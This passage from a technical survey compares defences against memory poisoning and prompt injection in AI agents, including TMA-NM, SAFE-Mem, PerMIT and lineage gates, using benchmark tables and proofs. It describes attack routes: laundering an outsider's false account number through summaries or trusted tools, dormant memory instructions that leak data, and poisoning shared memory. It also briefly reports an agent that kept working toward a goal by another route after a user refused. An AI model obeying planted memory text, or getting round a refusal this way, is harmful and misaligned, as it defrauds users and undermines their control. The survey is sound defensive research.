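The system can also work without a judge by assigning a weight of 1 to every entry the agent has just retrieved. The label then survives any number of rounds at any threshold below 1, but label creep is faster. The developers used this setting in their main tests. It still fails if the system doesn't identify the email as one of the note's sources, because a note without parents counts as trusted. A strict mode blocks sensitive actions that rest on notes without parents, including reminders that the user saved directly.

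### Labels from the channel

In Louck's system, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), a monitor assigns each item one of four origins based on its channel, and that origin determines what the item may support. The system does not use estimates of influence.

| Origin | What the item may support |
|---|---|
| User | Consequential actions |
| Trusted tool | Consequential actions |
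| Agent | Answers |
| Untrusted outside source | No action, though it may appear in answers with its source |

A note that draws on several sources takes the label of the least trusted one, as in Denning's lattice. The same rule applies to tool results. The monitor has no access to what happens inside a tool, so it labels the result based on the inputs. A result is trusted only if the tool is on a list of authoritative tools and every argument and retrieved memory that the agent passed to it was trusted.

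This changes what happens to the claim about account 4471.

| Route | What a careless system records | What TMA-NM records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent summarizes the email | Written by the agent | Untrusted, like the email |
| A company tool translates the email | Returned by a trusted tool | Untrusted, like the text it received |
| The outsider plants three copies | Three sources agree | Three untrusted items, none of which counts as confirmation |

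Labelling whole notes is crude because if a summary combines Finance's approval of account 5520 with the outsider's claim about 4471, both become untrusted. Xu and colleagues instead label each claim that matters to an action by the sources that support it, so the approval of 5520 could remain trusted. Their system must determine which sources support which claim, and when it can't, it assumes the least trusted of the possible sources.

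TMA-NM also records its verdicts in a log where each line includes a hash of the previous one, so a later change to any line is detectable. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but an auditor can use it to notice, for example, that one channel has suddenly started producing many trusted entries.

### What happens when the agent tries to pay

Before a consequential action, the monitor applies a short algorithm. For a payment, it works as follows.

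1. Find the value that matters for security, here the account number 4471.
2. Find the untrusted memories that led the agent towards that value. If there are none, allow the payment.
3. Count the independent trusted principals that vouch for the value. If there are at least two, raise the standing of the untrusted memories and allow the payment.
4. If the user has given a fresh approval for this exact payment, use it up and allow the payment.
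5. Otherwise, refuse.

If only the outsider's email supports account 4471, the payment fails at step 5. If the account is in Finance's register and the bank's own service confirms it, the payment passes at step 3. If only the register supports the account, the employee has to confirm it.

Her approval names the tool, the account and the amount, and includes a random number and the time. The gate accepts it once, for that payment only.

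Two principals count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, belong to different organisations or administrative domains, and do not draw on the same data. Two services from one vendor therefore count as one. Louck tested this rule by letting the attacker control some of the vouching principals. No attacks succeeded with one compromised principal. With two from the same domain, 67% of attacks succeeded against a monitor that only counted names, and none succeeded against a monitor that checked domains. With two from different domains, 67% succeeded against both monitors, but requiring three principals stopped them. He recommends requiring two principals for routine, reversible actions and three or more for large payments, permission changes and bulk data transfers.

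Step 2 is difficult because the monitor has to determine which memories the account number came from. It can read the number itself from the structured payment request, but if an attacker spreads the digits over several notes and the agent assembles them in its context, no single note contains the number. Louck concedes that TMA-NM may miss this attack and suggests attaching unforgeable tokens to individual values, much as CaMeL and FIDES track values within a session.

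### Three theorems and a small model

Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to item x. Louck calls the defence malleable if an attacker can find an item x and a laundering step t such that

D(t(x)) > D(x).

The attacker has then raised the item's authority merely by transforming it. The idea comes from nonmalleable information flow.

He states three theorems about a simplified agent that writes, rewords, retrieves and acts on memories.

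- A gate that decides from an item's content, or from derivation links that depend on its content, is malleable and will at some point let an untrusted item authorize an action.
- Without origin labels set at the time of writing, the same failure occurs.
- With such labels, and with elevation only by enough independent trusted principals or a fresh user approval, it never occurs.

A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, confirmed all three theorems for a model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two principals. For the first theorem, it found a short failing run in which the system stores untrusted text, rewords it and acts on it. For the third, it checked all 3,270 reachable states and found no violation.

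Real agents have more than three memories, so Louck used an invariant to extend the third theorem. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. The model checker verified that each step preserves it, even from states the system would never reach. Louck argued by hand that the number of memories and sessions makes no difference, because writing uses only empty slots, rewording doesn't change the fields that the gate reads, elevation needs two trusted principals, and acting requires the condition the theorem is meant to protect. The argument is convincing, but there is not yet a fully machine-checked proof that covers any number of memories.

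The theorems are weaker than their names suggest. The necessity theorem shows that this design fails if items aren't labeled when they are written, but not that every safe design needs such labels. The model also treats summarizing as rewording an item in place, which leaves its origin field unchanged. In a real agent, the summary is a new note, and the monitor has to carry the label over correctly. Jiang and colleagues add that a proof about a model cannot establish that the deployed software follows the model. Louck did test the decision code itself, over 120 configurations and 64 sets of vouching principals.

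### Tests on eight models

Louck ran TMA-NM and four alternatives on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The table shows percentages of runs, and the laundering column averages the three routes.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
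|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Capabilities and information flow | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Content scoring did no better against laundering than no defence, since a laundered note reads like any other. To check whether a stricter judge would help, Louck had a model rate memories for maliciousness and varied the score at which the gate blocked them. Stopping every laundering attack also meant blocking every legitimate action. The strictest setting that let all legitimate actions through let 25.9% of the attacks succeed.

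Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 74% of runs with summaries, 68% with repeated tool output and 61% with planted copies. The lineage defence reduced the rate for planted copies to 0% but left the other two unchanged, so its average attack success rate was 47%.

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts on each route, which puts the true success rate for attacks like these between 0% and about 2%, with 95% confidence. This result follows largely from the design. The benchmark's origin labels were correct, and the gate rejects untrusted values whatever the model does, so the choice of model affected only how many attacks reached the gate. A defence that refused everything would also stop every attack, and *Utility Under Attack* (2026) makes the general point that attack success rates do not show how much usefulness a defence removes. TMA-NM still allowed every legitimate action that two trusted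 principals had confirmed, as the third column shows, but every other action based on outside information required the user's approval, as the last column shows. Louck did not measure how often real companies have two independent sources for a routine payment.

In a separate test on the same models, he removed one part at a time to find out what each contributes. Some attacks were blatant, some were disguised, and some were written by someone who knew TMA-NM and inserted false confirmations such as "Finance-verified".

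| Version | Blatant | Disguised | False confirmations | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44% | 28% | 22% | 96% |
| Complete TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Without origin labels | 44% | 28% | 22% | 96% |
| Without elevation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Without the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

The origin labels provide all of the protection. Without elevation, the agent could no longer use outside information that trusted principals had confirmed, and it completed about a fifth fewer tasks.

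Two further tests came closer to real use. With mem0, one of the memory products Kwon tested, attacks succeeded in 50% of runs without a defence and in none of 96 with TMA-NM. The labels survived mem0's rewriting because the monitor keeps them in its own records. Louck also rebuilt four published memory attacks, which succeeded in 38.2% of runs without a defence and in none of 1,152 with TMA-NM. The most successful attack lies dormant in memory and later sends data to an outsider. It worked in 78% of runs, and the lineage defence made no difference.

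### Were the rival defences fair?

Louck wrote both the benchmark and the versions of the rival defences that he tested on it. He describes each version as the strongest faithful example of its kind, but two of them depend on assumptions that determine the result.

His version of capabilities and information flow treats everything in memory as clean, so it allows poisoned memories by definition and its figures match those for no defence. Jiang and colleagues object that this result applies only to the configuration he tested and does not show that every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES would fail. A company could, for instance, have FIDES mark all retrieved memories as untrusted, though this would also trigger questions about many harmless ones.

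His lineage defence assumes that the agent's summary loses its link to the outside email and that the system trusts notes without a link. MemLineage trusts such notes by default, but in its own tests the software counted whatever the agent had just retrieved as a parent, so the link survived and the attack failed. The two papers agree about what happens once a link is gone but differ over how easily an attacker can remove it. Neither tested the other's software.

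Louck also tested a stricter lineage rule that refuses an action unless a clear link leads to a trusted source. Across three models, the rule cut the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to zero, but attacks through trusted tools still succeeded in 74% of runs. It also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear. These results support his main argument, because a link to a trusted tool is real even when the tool is only repeating an outsider's text. They also suggest that lineage systems could close much of the gap by giving tool results the label of their inputs, as TMA-NM does.

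### When the label is wrong

TMA-NM depends on correct origin labels, which Louck proposes to secure with authenticated connections and signed tool responses. These measures establish which tool sent a message, but a genuine tool can still deliver text written by an unknown third party.

Suppose suppliers can edit their own profiles in the company's contact system, and the outsider enters account 4471 in his. When the agent looks up the supplier's details, its request contains nothing untrusted, and the reply comes from a company tool over a secure connection. If that tool is on the list of authoritative tools, TMA-NM labels the account number as trusted. The rule about inputs doesn't help, because the outsider's text was already inside the tool. Xu and colleagues also distinguish an authenticated tool from clean content, and their system lowers the label of a trusted tool's output when the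 tool has read outside data. Jiang and colleagues treat all tool output as untrusted until someone approves the exact value, which is safer but requires asking the user more questions.

Text in the user's input box can come from someone else, if a link filled it in or the user pasted it from an email. Jiang and colleagues count only typed text as the user's and treat pasted text as untrusted.

A correct label may also be too broad. TMA-NM lets any trusted tool support any consequential action, although a tool's actual authority is usually narrower. It would probably have allowed the caterer's $6,000 order for reception refreshments, because the purchasing database behind that mistake was a genuine company source. To stop that order, the record would have to state which permissions each source may grant.

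Finally, an outsider's claim can reach the gate through an employee. TMA-NM lets untrusted memories appear in answers, so the agent may tell her that, according to an outside email, Finance has approved account 4471. If she then types "pay account 4471", the number comes from the user, and no label shows where she got it. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) raises the similar possibility that when the agent asks a user for an account number, the user may read the false one back from the same email. A company can guard against this by checking every account number against the supplier register, including those its employees type.

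## How can information from untrusted sources still be used?

Much of the information an agent needs, such as delivery dates, hotel addresses and printer fixes, comes from emails, web pages and documents whose authors have no authority over the agent. A memory that excludes all this material is safe but not very useful.

### What refusal costs

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback with a simulated email assistant. In the attack, one email puts an instruction in the assistant's memory. The instruction has no effect until the user mentions a subject such as taxes or health, and the assistant then forwards her message to the attacker. A program rewrote the email for up to 40 rounds to suit each memory system. On Gemini 3.1 Pro without a defence, 80% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the memory system, even when 100 harmless sessions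 came between the email and the user's message.

The researchers then tried four defences and checked how well the assistant still performed seven kinds of ordinary tasks. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that stores past conversations in searchable pieces.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Average task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% |
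| Store nothing from sessions that read email | 5% | 71% |
| Cut every entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Block sending once untrusted text enters the session | 0% | 71% |

Under each of the two defences that averaged 71%, the assistant failed at least one kind of task almost every time. For example, if the software blocks sending, the assistant cannot read an email and then reply to it. Das and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the user. People who mostly want the assistant to recall facts lose least if it stores nothing from email sessions, while people who have it write many replies do better if it stores only their own messages.

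None of these defences adjusts to what the user wants the information for. A stranger's email is a good source for finding out what he wrote, but a bad one for deciding whom to pay.

### Five levels of use

*SAFE-Mem* (October 2026) builds on that difference by sorting memory entries into five kinds, according to how much of the agent's behavior each entry would constrain if the agent accepted it.

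| Kind | Example | What it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "The email claims that Finance approved account 4471" | Nothing |
| Attribute | "The printing firm is based in Leeds" | Answers about the firm |
| Preference | "Ann prefers paper invoices" | Choices made for Ann |
| Rule | "Payments above $1,000 need a purchase order" | Every payment above $1,000 |
| Permission | "The agent may pay account 5520" | What the agent may do |

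When the agent saves an entry c, a model decides its kind, κ(c), from the wording. The system also records the entry's authority, α(c), which is the strongest kind its source may establish. This depends only on the channel. The user's own messages can establish anything up to a permission, though only for matters that concern that user. Another person in a conversation can establish attributes of himself. Emails, web pages and documents can establish only descriptions. The entry then serves at the lower of the two levels:

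λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c))

An attacker who controls the wording can make the model choose a high κ, but this gains him nothing because the minimum of κ and α cannot exceed α. The content of an entry can therefore only reduce what the entry may do, as with scanners in the gate's formula.

When the user makes a request, a model performs a second classification to determine which kind of entry is needed to answer it. The model receives only the request, so a planted note cannot influence the result. The system then searches only entries whose level is high enough. For anything above a description, the entry's authority must also cover the person the request concerns.

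An outsider's email contained the note "Finance has approved payments to account 4471." The note is worded as a permission, but an outsider can only provide descriptions, so it is treated as a description.

| Request | Kind of entry needed | What happens to the note |
|---|---|---|
| "What was in Friday's email about account 4471?" | Description | The agent reports the claim and where it came from |
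| "Pay the printing firm's invoice" | At least an attribute (the firm's account number) | The system withholds the note |

When the agent calls a tool, SAFE-Mem also checks each identifier in the call, such as an account number. It refuses the call if an identifier is missing from the user's request and appears only in memory entries below the attribute level. A payment to 4471 would therefore fail even if the model had mistaken the payment request for a request for information.

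This check covers only identifiers that come from memory. If the agent takes the number straight from the email it has just opened, no memory entry contains 4471 and the check does not apply. A company would need something like FIDES for that case. SAFE-Mem also does not record which approvals a user's job allows her to give, so it cannot replace the supplier register.

### When the user asks the agent to remember something

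Users often want to give outside information a higher level. For example, if an employee writes, "Keep the payment terms in this document," SAFE-Mem raises those terms, but only to the kind she asked for. If she asks the agent to remember a preference, nothing in the document can become a permission.

A model reads only the user's own messages to decide whether the user wants the agent to remember something. A test paired each of 249 genuine requests with a document that contained an attack. On three models, the system raised the authority of the entry the user had asked for in 90% to 94% of cases and never raised that of the attacker's entry. The protection fails if the user is persuaded to make the request. For example, if the assistant offers to remember a web page's recommendation and the user agrees, the recommendation gains the user's authority.

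### SAFE-Mem, TMA-NM and MemLineage compared

*SAFE-Mem* reports tests on GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash. The researchers put 6,240 cases into one user's memory and then asked questions. An attack counted as successful if the agent's answer endorsed or acted on the planted claim, but not if the answer only reported what a document contained. The table gives the range across the four models.

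| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Explicit requests to remember honoured | Mere suggestions not repeated as facts about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9–49.8% | 71.5–79.5% | 35.1–45.8% |
| MemLineage | 8.3–45.4% | 67.9–81.1% | 35.3–56.5% |
| TMA-NM | 0.5–2.7% | 2.0–9.6% | 94.7–98.7% |
| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2% | 83.1–86.3% | 48.4–51.4% |

TMA-NM stopped slightly more attacks than SAFE-Mem on three of the four models, but it carried out almost no requests to remember something. SAFE-Mem carried out more of these requests than an undefended memory did, partly because it also stores the user's original sentences.

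SAFE-Mem does worse in the last column, which covers cases where a document only suggests something about the user, such as that she likes a certain brand. Its answers repeated about half of these suggestions as facts about her. TMA-NM rarely did so, but a memory that withholds nearly everything will score well on this measure.

GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. It agreed with human reviewers on 83.5% of a sample of 200. In most of the disagreements, it counted a harmless answer as a successful attack, so the true attack rates may be somewhat lower.

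Much of SAFE-Mem's protection comes from withholding unsuitable entries from the model. When the researchers instead showed the model all of them with the label "description", attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% on GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% on GPT-4o-mini. They also rewrote the attacks to exploit the design, for example by adding a forged request to remember the planted claim. On Claude Haiku 5.5, this raised the success rate from 10.9% to 30.9% against an undefended memory, but only from 1.5% to 2.1% against SAFE-Mem.

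The rule about whom an entry's authority covers matters when several people share a memory. In a test with patient records, one user planted reasoning meant to make the agent look up the wrong patient for another user. With SAFE-Mem, the agent wrote code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, but the check on tool calls blocked all of it. Without the rule, 44.4% of the attacks ran. TMA-NM also blocked every attack, but it removed 70.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, while SAFE-Mem removed 2.0%.

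### Two meanings of "full utility"

With TMA-NM, the agent fulfilled at most 9.6% of requests to remember something in these tests, yet Louck reports that TMA-NM works "at full legitimate utility". Both results can be right because they measure different things. Louck measured how often TMA-NM allowed a legitimate action after two independent trusted principals had confirmed the value it relied on. The SAFE-Mem tests measured how often the agent answered a question with something the user had asked it to remember. Most of those entries reached memory alongside outside text, and nobody had confirmed them.

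The researchers also applied TMA-NM more strictly than Louck describes it. His design lets untrusted memories appear in answers, as long as the agent names their source. The version in the table withheld every entry derived from outside text, even from answers. The researchers also tried a looser version that restricted only values that matter for security. On Qwen3.8-Flash, it fulfilled 76.3% of requests to remember but let 35.3% of the attacks succeed. Louck would not count most of those successful attacks as failures, because his guarantee excludes biased answers, which he says remain common under TMA-NM.

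MemLineage performs poorly for a similar reason. It checks sensitive actions, while this benchmark scores answers. A company whose agent only makes payments might therefore reasonably prefer TMA-NM, but TMA-NM's guarantee doesn't cover most of what can go wrong with an assistant that advises people.

### Hiding the text until someone approves it

SAFE-Mem still depends on models to classify sentences and requests correctly. PerMIT, which Jiang and colleagues published in October 2026, instead hides untrusted text from the planning model until a person or another model approves it. Like Willison's two-model pattern, it has a separate reader, which can search untrusted memory but cannot call tools. The planning model receives only handles, which are identifiers such as h2 that reveal nothing about the text they stand for. The planning model can use memory in seven ways.

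| Operation | Purpose | What the planning model receives |
|---|---|---|
| write | Save a note it has composed | Acknowledgement |
| recall | Read an entry | The text if trusted, otherwise a handle |
| fill | Have the reader find a value in untrusted memory | Handle |
| crystallize | Have the reader summarize untrusted memory | Handle |
| display | Show an entry to the user | Acknowledgement |
| confirm | Request approval of an exact value for one tool | "Accept" or "reject" |
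| evict | Delete an entry | Acknowledgement |

Everything a tool returns, text the user pastes, and summaries the reader writes all enter memory as untrusted. The outsider's email would therefore go through the following steps.

1. The agent opens the email. The software stores the text as untrusted and gives the planning model the handle h1.
2. Weeks later, the employee types "Pay the printing firm's $1,800 invoice". The planning model uses "fill" to look for the firm's account number and receives h2. It would have received the same reply if the reader had found nothing.
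3. The planning model requests a payment of $1,800 to h2. The amount passes because the employee typed it, but the handle triggers the gate.
4. The gate shows her the number 4471, the tool that would use it and the channel it came from. Any claims by the sender appear separately, marked as unverified.
5. If she rejects the number, no payment takes place. If she accepts it, the software makes the payment and saves a confirmed copy of 4471 for use with the payment tool.

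The planning model never reads the claim that Finance has approved the account, so the claim cannot influence it. The attacker can still influence only the employee's decision.

### What PerMIT's two theorems guarantee

Under Action Integrity, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value she has approved, character for character, for that tool. This holds regardless of what the planning model does or what an attacker writes.

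Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂. They start from the same trusted memory and have the same typed input, random choices and schedule, but their untrusted texts may differ in any way. Let D(ρ) be the complete record of what the system displayed to the user and what she decided, and let B(ρ) be everything the planning model observably does. Then

D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) ⇒ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂).

Suppose one version of the email contains a hidden order to forward the payroll file and another does not. If the employee sees the same screens and makes the same decisions in both runs, the agent behaves the same way. An attacker who wants to change the agent's behaviour must therefore change what she sees or decides. He can still get 4471 onto the screen instead of 5520, and the theorem does not protect against this if she accepts it.

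Jiang and colleagues wrote the proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. Lean confirmed both theorems for one user's memory and for runs of any length, whereas Louck had to argue by hand that his result extends beyond a small model. Lean did not check the rules for sharing memory among users, or how approvals of many calls at once fit into the full system.

Both theorems assume that the screen shows the value faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that an approval means the user wants that value used with that tool. A user who clicks without reading breaks this assumption, and so does a model that approves the wrong value on the user's behalf.

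### PerMIT on the Trojan Hippo attacks

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT against Das and colleagues' attacks using four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack even without a defence, so its results can't show whether PerMIT offers protection. The table shows results for two of the other three models. The first two rows are for tests with a searchable store of past conversations.

| Setup | Kimi K2.5: attacks that succeeded | Kimi K2.5: task success | GPT-5.4: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4: task success |
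|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 68% | 20% | 99% |
| Sending blocked after untrusted text | 0% | 48% | 0% | 67% |
| PerMIT, accepts every request | 10% | 91% | 0% | 89% |
| PerMIT, always decides correctly | 0% | 91% | 0% | 89% |
| PerMIT, the agent's own model decides | 0% | 91% | 0% | 83% |
| PerMIT, a small Qwen model decides | 0% | 71% | 0% | 84% |

PerMIT made Kimi K2.5 more useful and GPT-5.4 less useful. It adds approvals and also replaces the way the agent searches its memory, so the comparison mixes the effects of both changes.

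In the version that accepts every request, only 10% of attacks on Kimi K2.5 succeeded, compared with 80% with the undefended store. Most of the protection therefore came before the approval step. The reader, which looks for a particular value such as an address, often returned a harmless one or refused the attack.

The zeros below that row are therefore weak evidence of how well models judge approval requests. The benchmark has 20 attack cases for each setup, so on Kimi K2.5 the approving model had about two attacks left to catch. A sample of 20 is also small enough that all the attacks would fail about one time in eight even if the true success rate were 10%. Jiang and colleagues did not search for attacks designed to fool the approving model, and they call this an open question.

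Their tests also exposed a programming mistake in one of the older defences. That defence blocks all sending after the assistant reads untrusted text, which should stop every attack, but 10% succeeded on GLM-5 with two of the memory systems. When the assistant searched the user's email, the software marked the session as untrusted in one record, but the sending tool checked a different record, so it still allowed sending.

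### Approving a value or approving one payment

In PerMIT, an approval covers one exact value for one tool, and the agent can reuse it. In TMA-NM, an approval covers one action with a particular account and amount, and expires once used. Suppose the employee has the agent pay the office cleaner the same $200 every week. If no two trusted sources confirm the account, TMA-NM requires 52 approvals a year. PerMIT requires approval only for the first payment, provided the agent keeps the confirmed copies.

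Reusing approvals creates a security gap when a payment contains several values. Suppose the employee once approved $1,800 for account 5520 and later $18,000 for account 6610. All four values are now approved for the payment tool, so PerMIT would let the agent pay $18,000 to account 5520 without asking her again. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that separately approved values can be combined in this way, and that approvals are not tied to a task and do not expire. The agent can also use an approved value with less sensitive tools, such as web search, and could disclose confidential information by doing so.

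Reusable approval seems a good tradeoff for a phone number or a delivery address, but it is too broad for payments unless the system also ties the account to a supplier and a maximum amount. Single-use approval avoids this problem only if people still read each request after approving dozens of them.

### How well people judge approval requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

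In a controlled study, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one routine request in each session with a dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught 89%, missing about one in nine. The company used these results to justify making automated review the default in its own product.

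People outside the software industry did better in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the actions that overstepped.

Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. For example, 73.9% of those asked let the assistant read private messages, against 35.3% in the group that decided on every action. Receiving fewer requests, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, did not make the rule writers more careful. However, nothing real was at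 stake, and Yan added some people directly to the rules group to enlarge it, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Besides fatigue, another problem is that many requests leave out what a person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about coding agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but can run anything the script contains.

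PerMIT's screen would have a similar weakness for payments. It would show the account number 4471 exactly, but an employee who has not memorized the printing firm's number could not tell that 4471 is wrong. She could decide much more easily if the request also showed the firm's number in the supplier register, 5520.

A refusal may also achieve less than the user expects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) quotes an interviewee who had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it still respected the limit. A permission rule should therefore block every available route to a forbidden outcome, such as paying an account outside the register.

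### How well models judge them

Models that approve requests do not get tired, but they sometimes reject legitimate ones. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the agents' own models rejected 9% to 14% of harmless approval requests, and two small Qwen models rejected 8% to 32%. The 32% rate came from a small model paired with Kimi K2.5, and task success in that pairing fell from 91% to 71%. The larger Qwen model was not consistently better, so a company would have to test an approving model together with its own agent.

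Automated reviewers also differ in what they read. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) compares the reviewers in three coding agents on tasks such as restarting services and deleting old files. Those in Claude Code and Qwen Code read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, while the one in Codex also reads shortened results. A reviewer that doesn't read tool results is harder to mislead with a planted document, but it has less information about the situation, and the attacker's words may still reach it inside a tool call. The paper's title indicates that reviewers check permissions better when they have an explicit statement of what the user authorized.

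### Pooling approvals across users

If many users need the same information, each of them has to review it. Jiang and colleagues propose letting these reviews accumulate. Each approval refers to exact content and a particular tool, and each user counts once. When an entry has N approvals, it becomes "community-confirmed", and others can use it without reviewing it themselves.

Agreement among several sources is useful for information that anybody can check, such as how to restore a phone's data connection, but not for permissions. For example, ten colleagues in Sales who approve account 4471 have no more authority over the supplier register than one of them does.

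A single rejection stops an entry's promotion and sends the entry to a panel of the next k eligible users who need it. If m of them accept the entry, its promotion can continue. If enough reject it, the system removes it from the shared memory. An attacker therefore cannot delete a good entry with one false complaint.

Jiang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the chance that a poisoned entry gets through in one attempt. Suppose the attacker controls f identities, of which s can sit on a panel. Let q be the chance that an honest reviewer catches the poison. If q is the same for ordinary reviews and panels, the bound is

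B = (1 − q)^(N − f) + P(X ≥ m − s),

where X is the number of honest panel members who wrongly accept the entry. Each of the k − s honest members does so with probability 1 − q. The first term covers an entry that passes without a complaint, and the second covers one that a panel clears.

In the main example, N is 10, f is 2, k is 31, m is 20, s is 1 and q is 0.6. For the entry to pass without a complaint, all eight honest reviewers must miss the poison, which has a probability of 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. For a panel to clear it, at least 19 of 30 honest members must accept it, which has a probability of about 0.83%. These add up to a bound of about 0.9% per attempt. Requiring more approvals lowers only the first probability, so the total stays above 0.83% unless the reviewers or the panel improve. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts at this rate would have a 59% chance of at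 least one success.

The calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If all eight use the same model and always miss the same attacks, the probability that they all miss the poison is 40%, the same as for one reviewer, instead of 0.07%. Simulations by Jiang and colleagues confirm that correlated mistakes increase the risk of both promoting poison and deleting good entries. The researchers recommend reviewers that use different models. Louck's rule that two confirming sources must not draw on the same data addresses the same danger.

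In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing cut the number of required approvals per person by 38%. Raising N from 3 to 14 made the bound 58 times smaller and added only 0.64 approvals per user.

In the smaller trial with real models, communities of up to 90 agents built shared notes on telephone support problems, and none of 12 planted attacks became community-confirmed. But each community used a single family of models for all exploring and reviewing, so the trial did not test the diversity that the researchers recommend.

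The notes improved later agents' scores on new support tasks by 14 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 for Kimi K2.5. GLM-5, which already solved nearly all the tasks, gained almost nothing. In banking tasks, where agents could look up the answers in documents, no model clearly benefited. On average, notes shared without approval helped more than filtered ones. Given notes from 90 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88% with the unfiltered collection of 71 entries and 80% with the community-confirmed collection of 48.

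## How can one check that a design obeys the principle?

TMA-NM, SAFE-Mem and PerMIT bring outside information back into use in different ways, but a reviewer can check all three the same way. The reviewer first lists what the gate reads and who can write each input, then rewords a note to see whether the verdict changes.

### Who can write what the gate reads

The review has four steps.

1. List every input that can change the gate's verdict, including default settings and stored history.
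2. For each input, name every person and program that can write it. If a stranger's email can lead the model to fill in a field, the stranger can write that field.
3. Treat any input that the item's author can write as self-description. Either remove it from the gate or let it do no more than turn "permit" into "refuse".
4. For each remaining input, name who keeps it correct and which decisions they are entitled to make.

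For a payment gate, the list might look like this.

| Input | Who can write it | What the gate may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "approved_by" field in the agent's notes | The agent, and so anyone whose text it reads | Ignore it |
| The agent's summary of the user's request | The agent, and so anyone whose text it reads | Ignore it |
| Session history in a file the agent can edit | The agent, and so anyone whose text it reads | Ignore it |
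| Account and amount in the proposed payment | The agent | Compare them with the register |
| Label of origin | The software that received the item | Rely on it, if the channel is secure |
| Supplier register | Finance | Rely on it for account numbers |

The model writes the account and amount, but the gate still has to read them because they are the action it is checking. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) recommends separately checking each argument that carries authority, as FIDES can do.

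The fourth step matters because a source that can inform a decision may have no authority to approve anything (Zhou and Zhang, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026).

Reviewers can easily miss an input that outsiders can influence through a model. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that never counts text in a tool's output as evidence. For sensitive actions, it requires the user to confirm the exact action on a trusted screen. In one test, however, another model replaced the screen and used the dialogue and the tools' results to decide whether the user had confirmed, so its mistakes could create false records of consent.

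### A gate that read the memory's own fields

*The Gate Was Reading the Memory's Own Lie*, from a software developer's June 2026 blog series, Self-Correcting Systems, illustrates the second step. It describes a gate that based its verdict on fields in the retrieved memory, including how sensitive the resource was and what the agent should do. When the developer labelled memories about a wire transfer, the distribution of access keys and the export of personal data as ordinary facts, the gate let all three operations through.

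The developer's second gate inferred the type of operation from the query and stopped all three. It handled all five test cases correctly, while the first gate had handled two. On five correctly labelled cases, however, the second gate scored three and the first scored five, because the second gate twice asked for verification when it should have blocked the action. The published code also retains the original mistake, because the gate falls back on the memory's own fields if the query doesn't look sensitive.

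In the comments on *The Gate Was Reading the Memory's Own Lie* (2026), a reader called ANP2 Network objected that the query is also the agent's own description of what it is about to do. *The Query Was Still a Lie. The Tool Call Told the Truth*, by Self-Correcting Systems, gives an example in which the query is "Take care of the partner setup" and the tool call sends a secret key to an outside company. The third gate therefore reads the tool call. It looks in a separate table for a permission that matches the agent, action, resource, recipient, scope and time. On seven new cases, the first gate was right once, the second three times and the third every time.

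These scores show only that each gate worked as its developer intended. The same person wrote the gates, the cases and the expected answers. The permission table was a simple list made for the test, with no rules about who could add to it.

### Changing the note and nothing else

The gate's formula, G(c, r, a) = G(c′, r, a), can also serve as a test. The tester saves a proposed payment and the system's record of the note, then submits both to the gate repeatedly, changing the note's text or metadata each time. If the verdict changes, the gate breaks the rule. She replays the saved payment instead of running the agent again because new wording might lead the model to propose a different payment.

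If the gate includes a scanner that can only block, the test only has to check that no wording produces "permit" when the record and the action call for a refusal.

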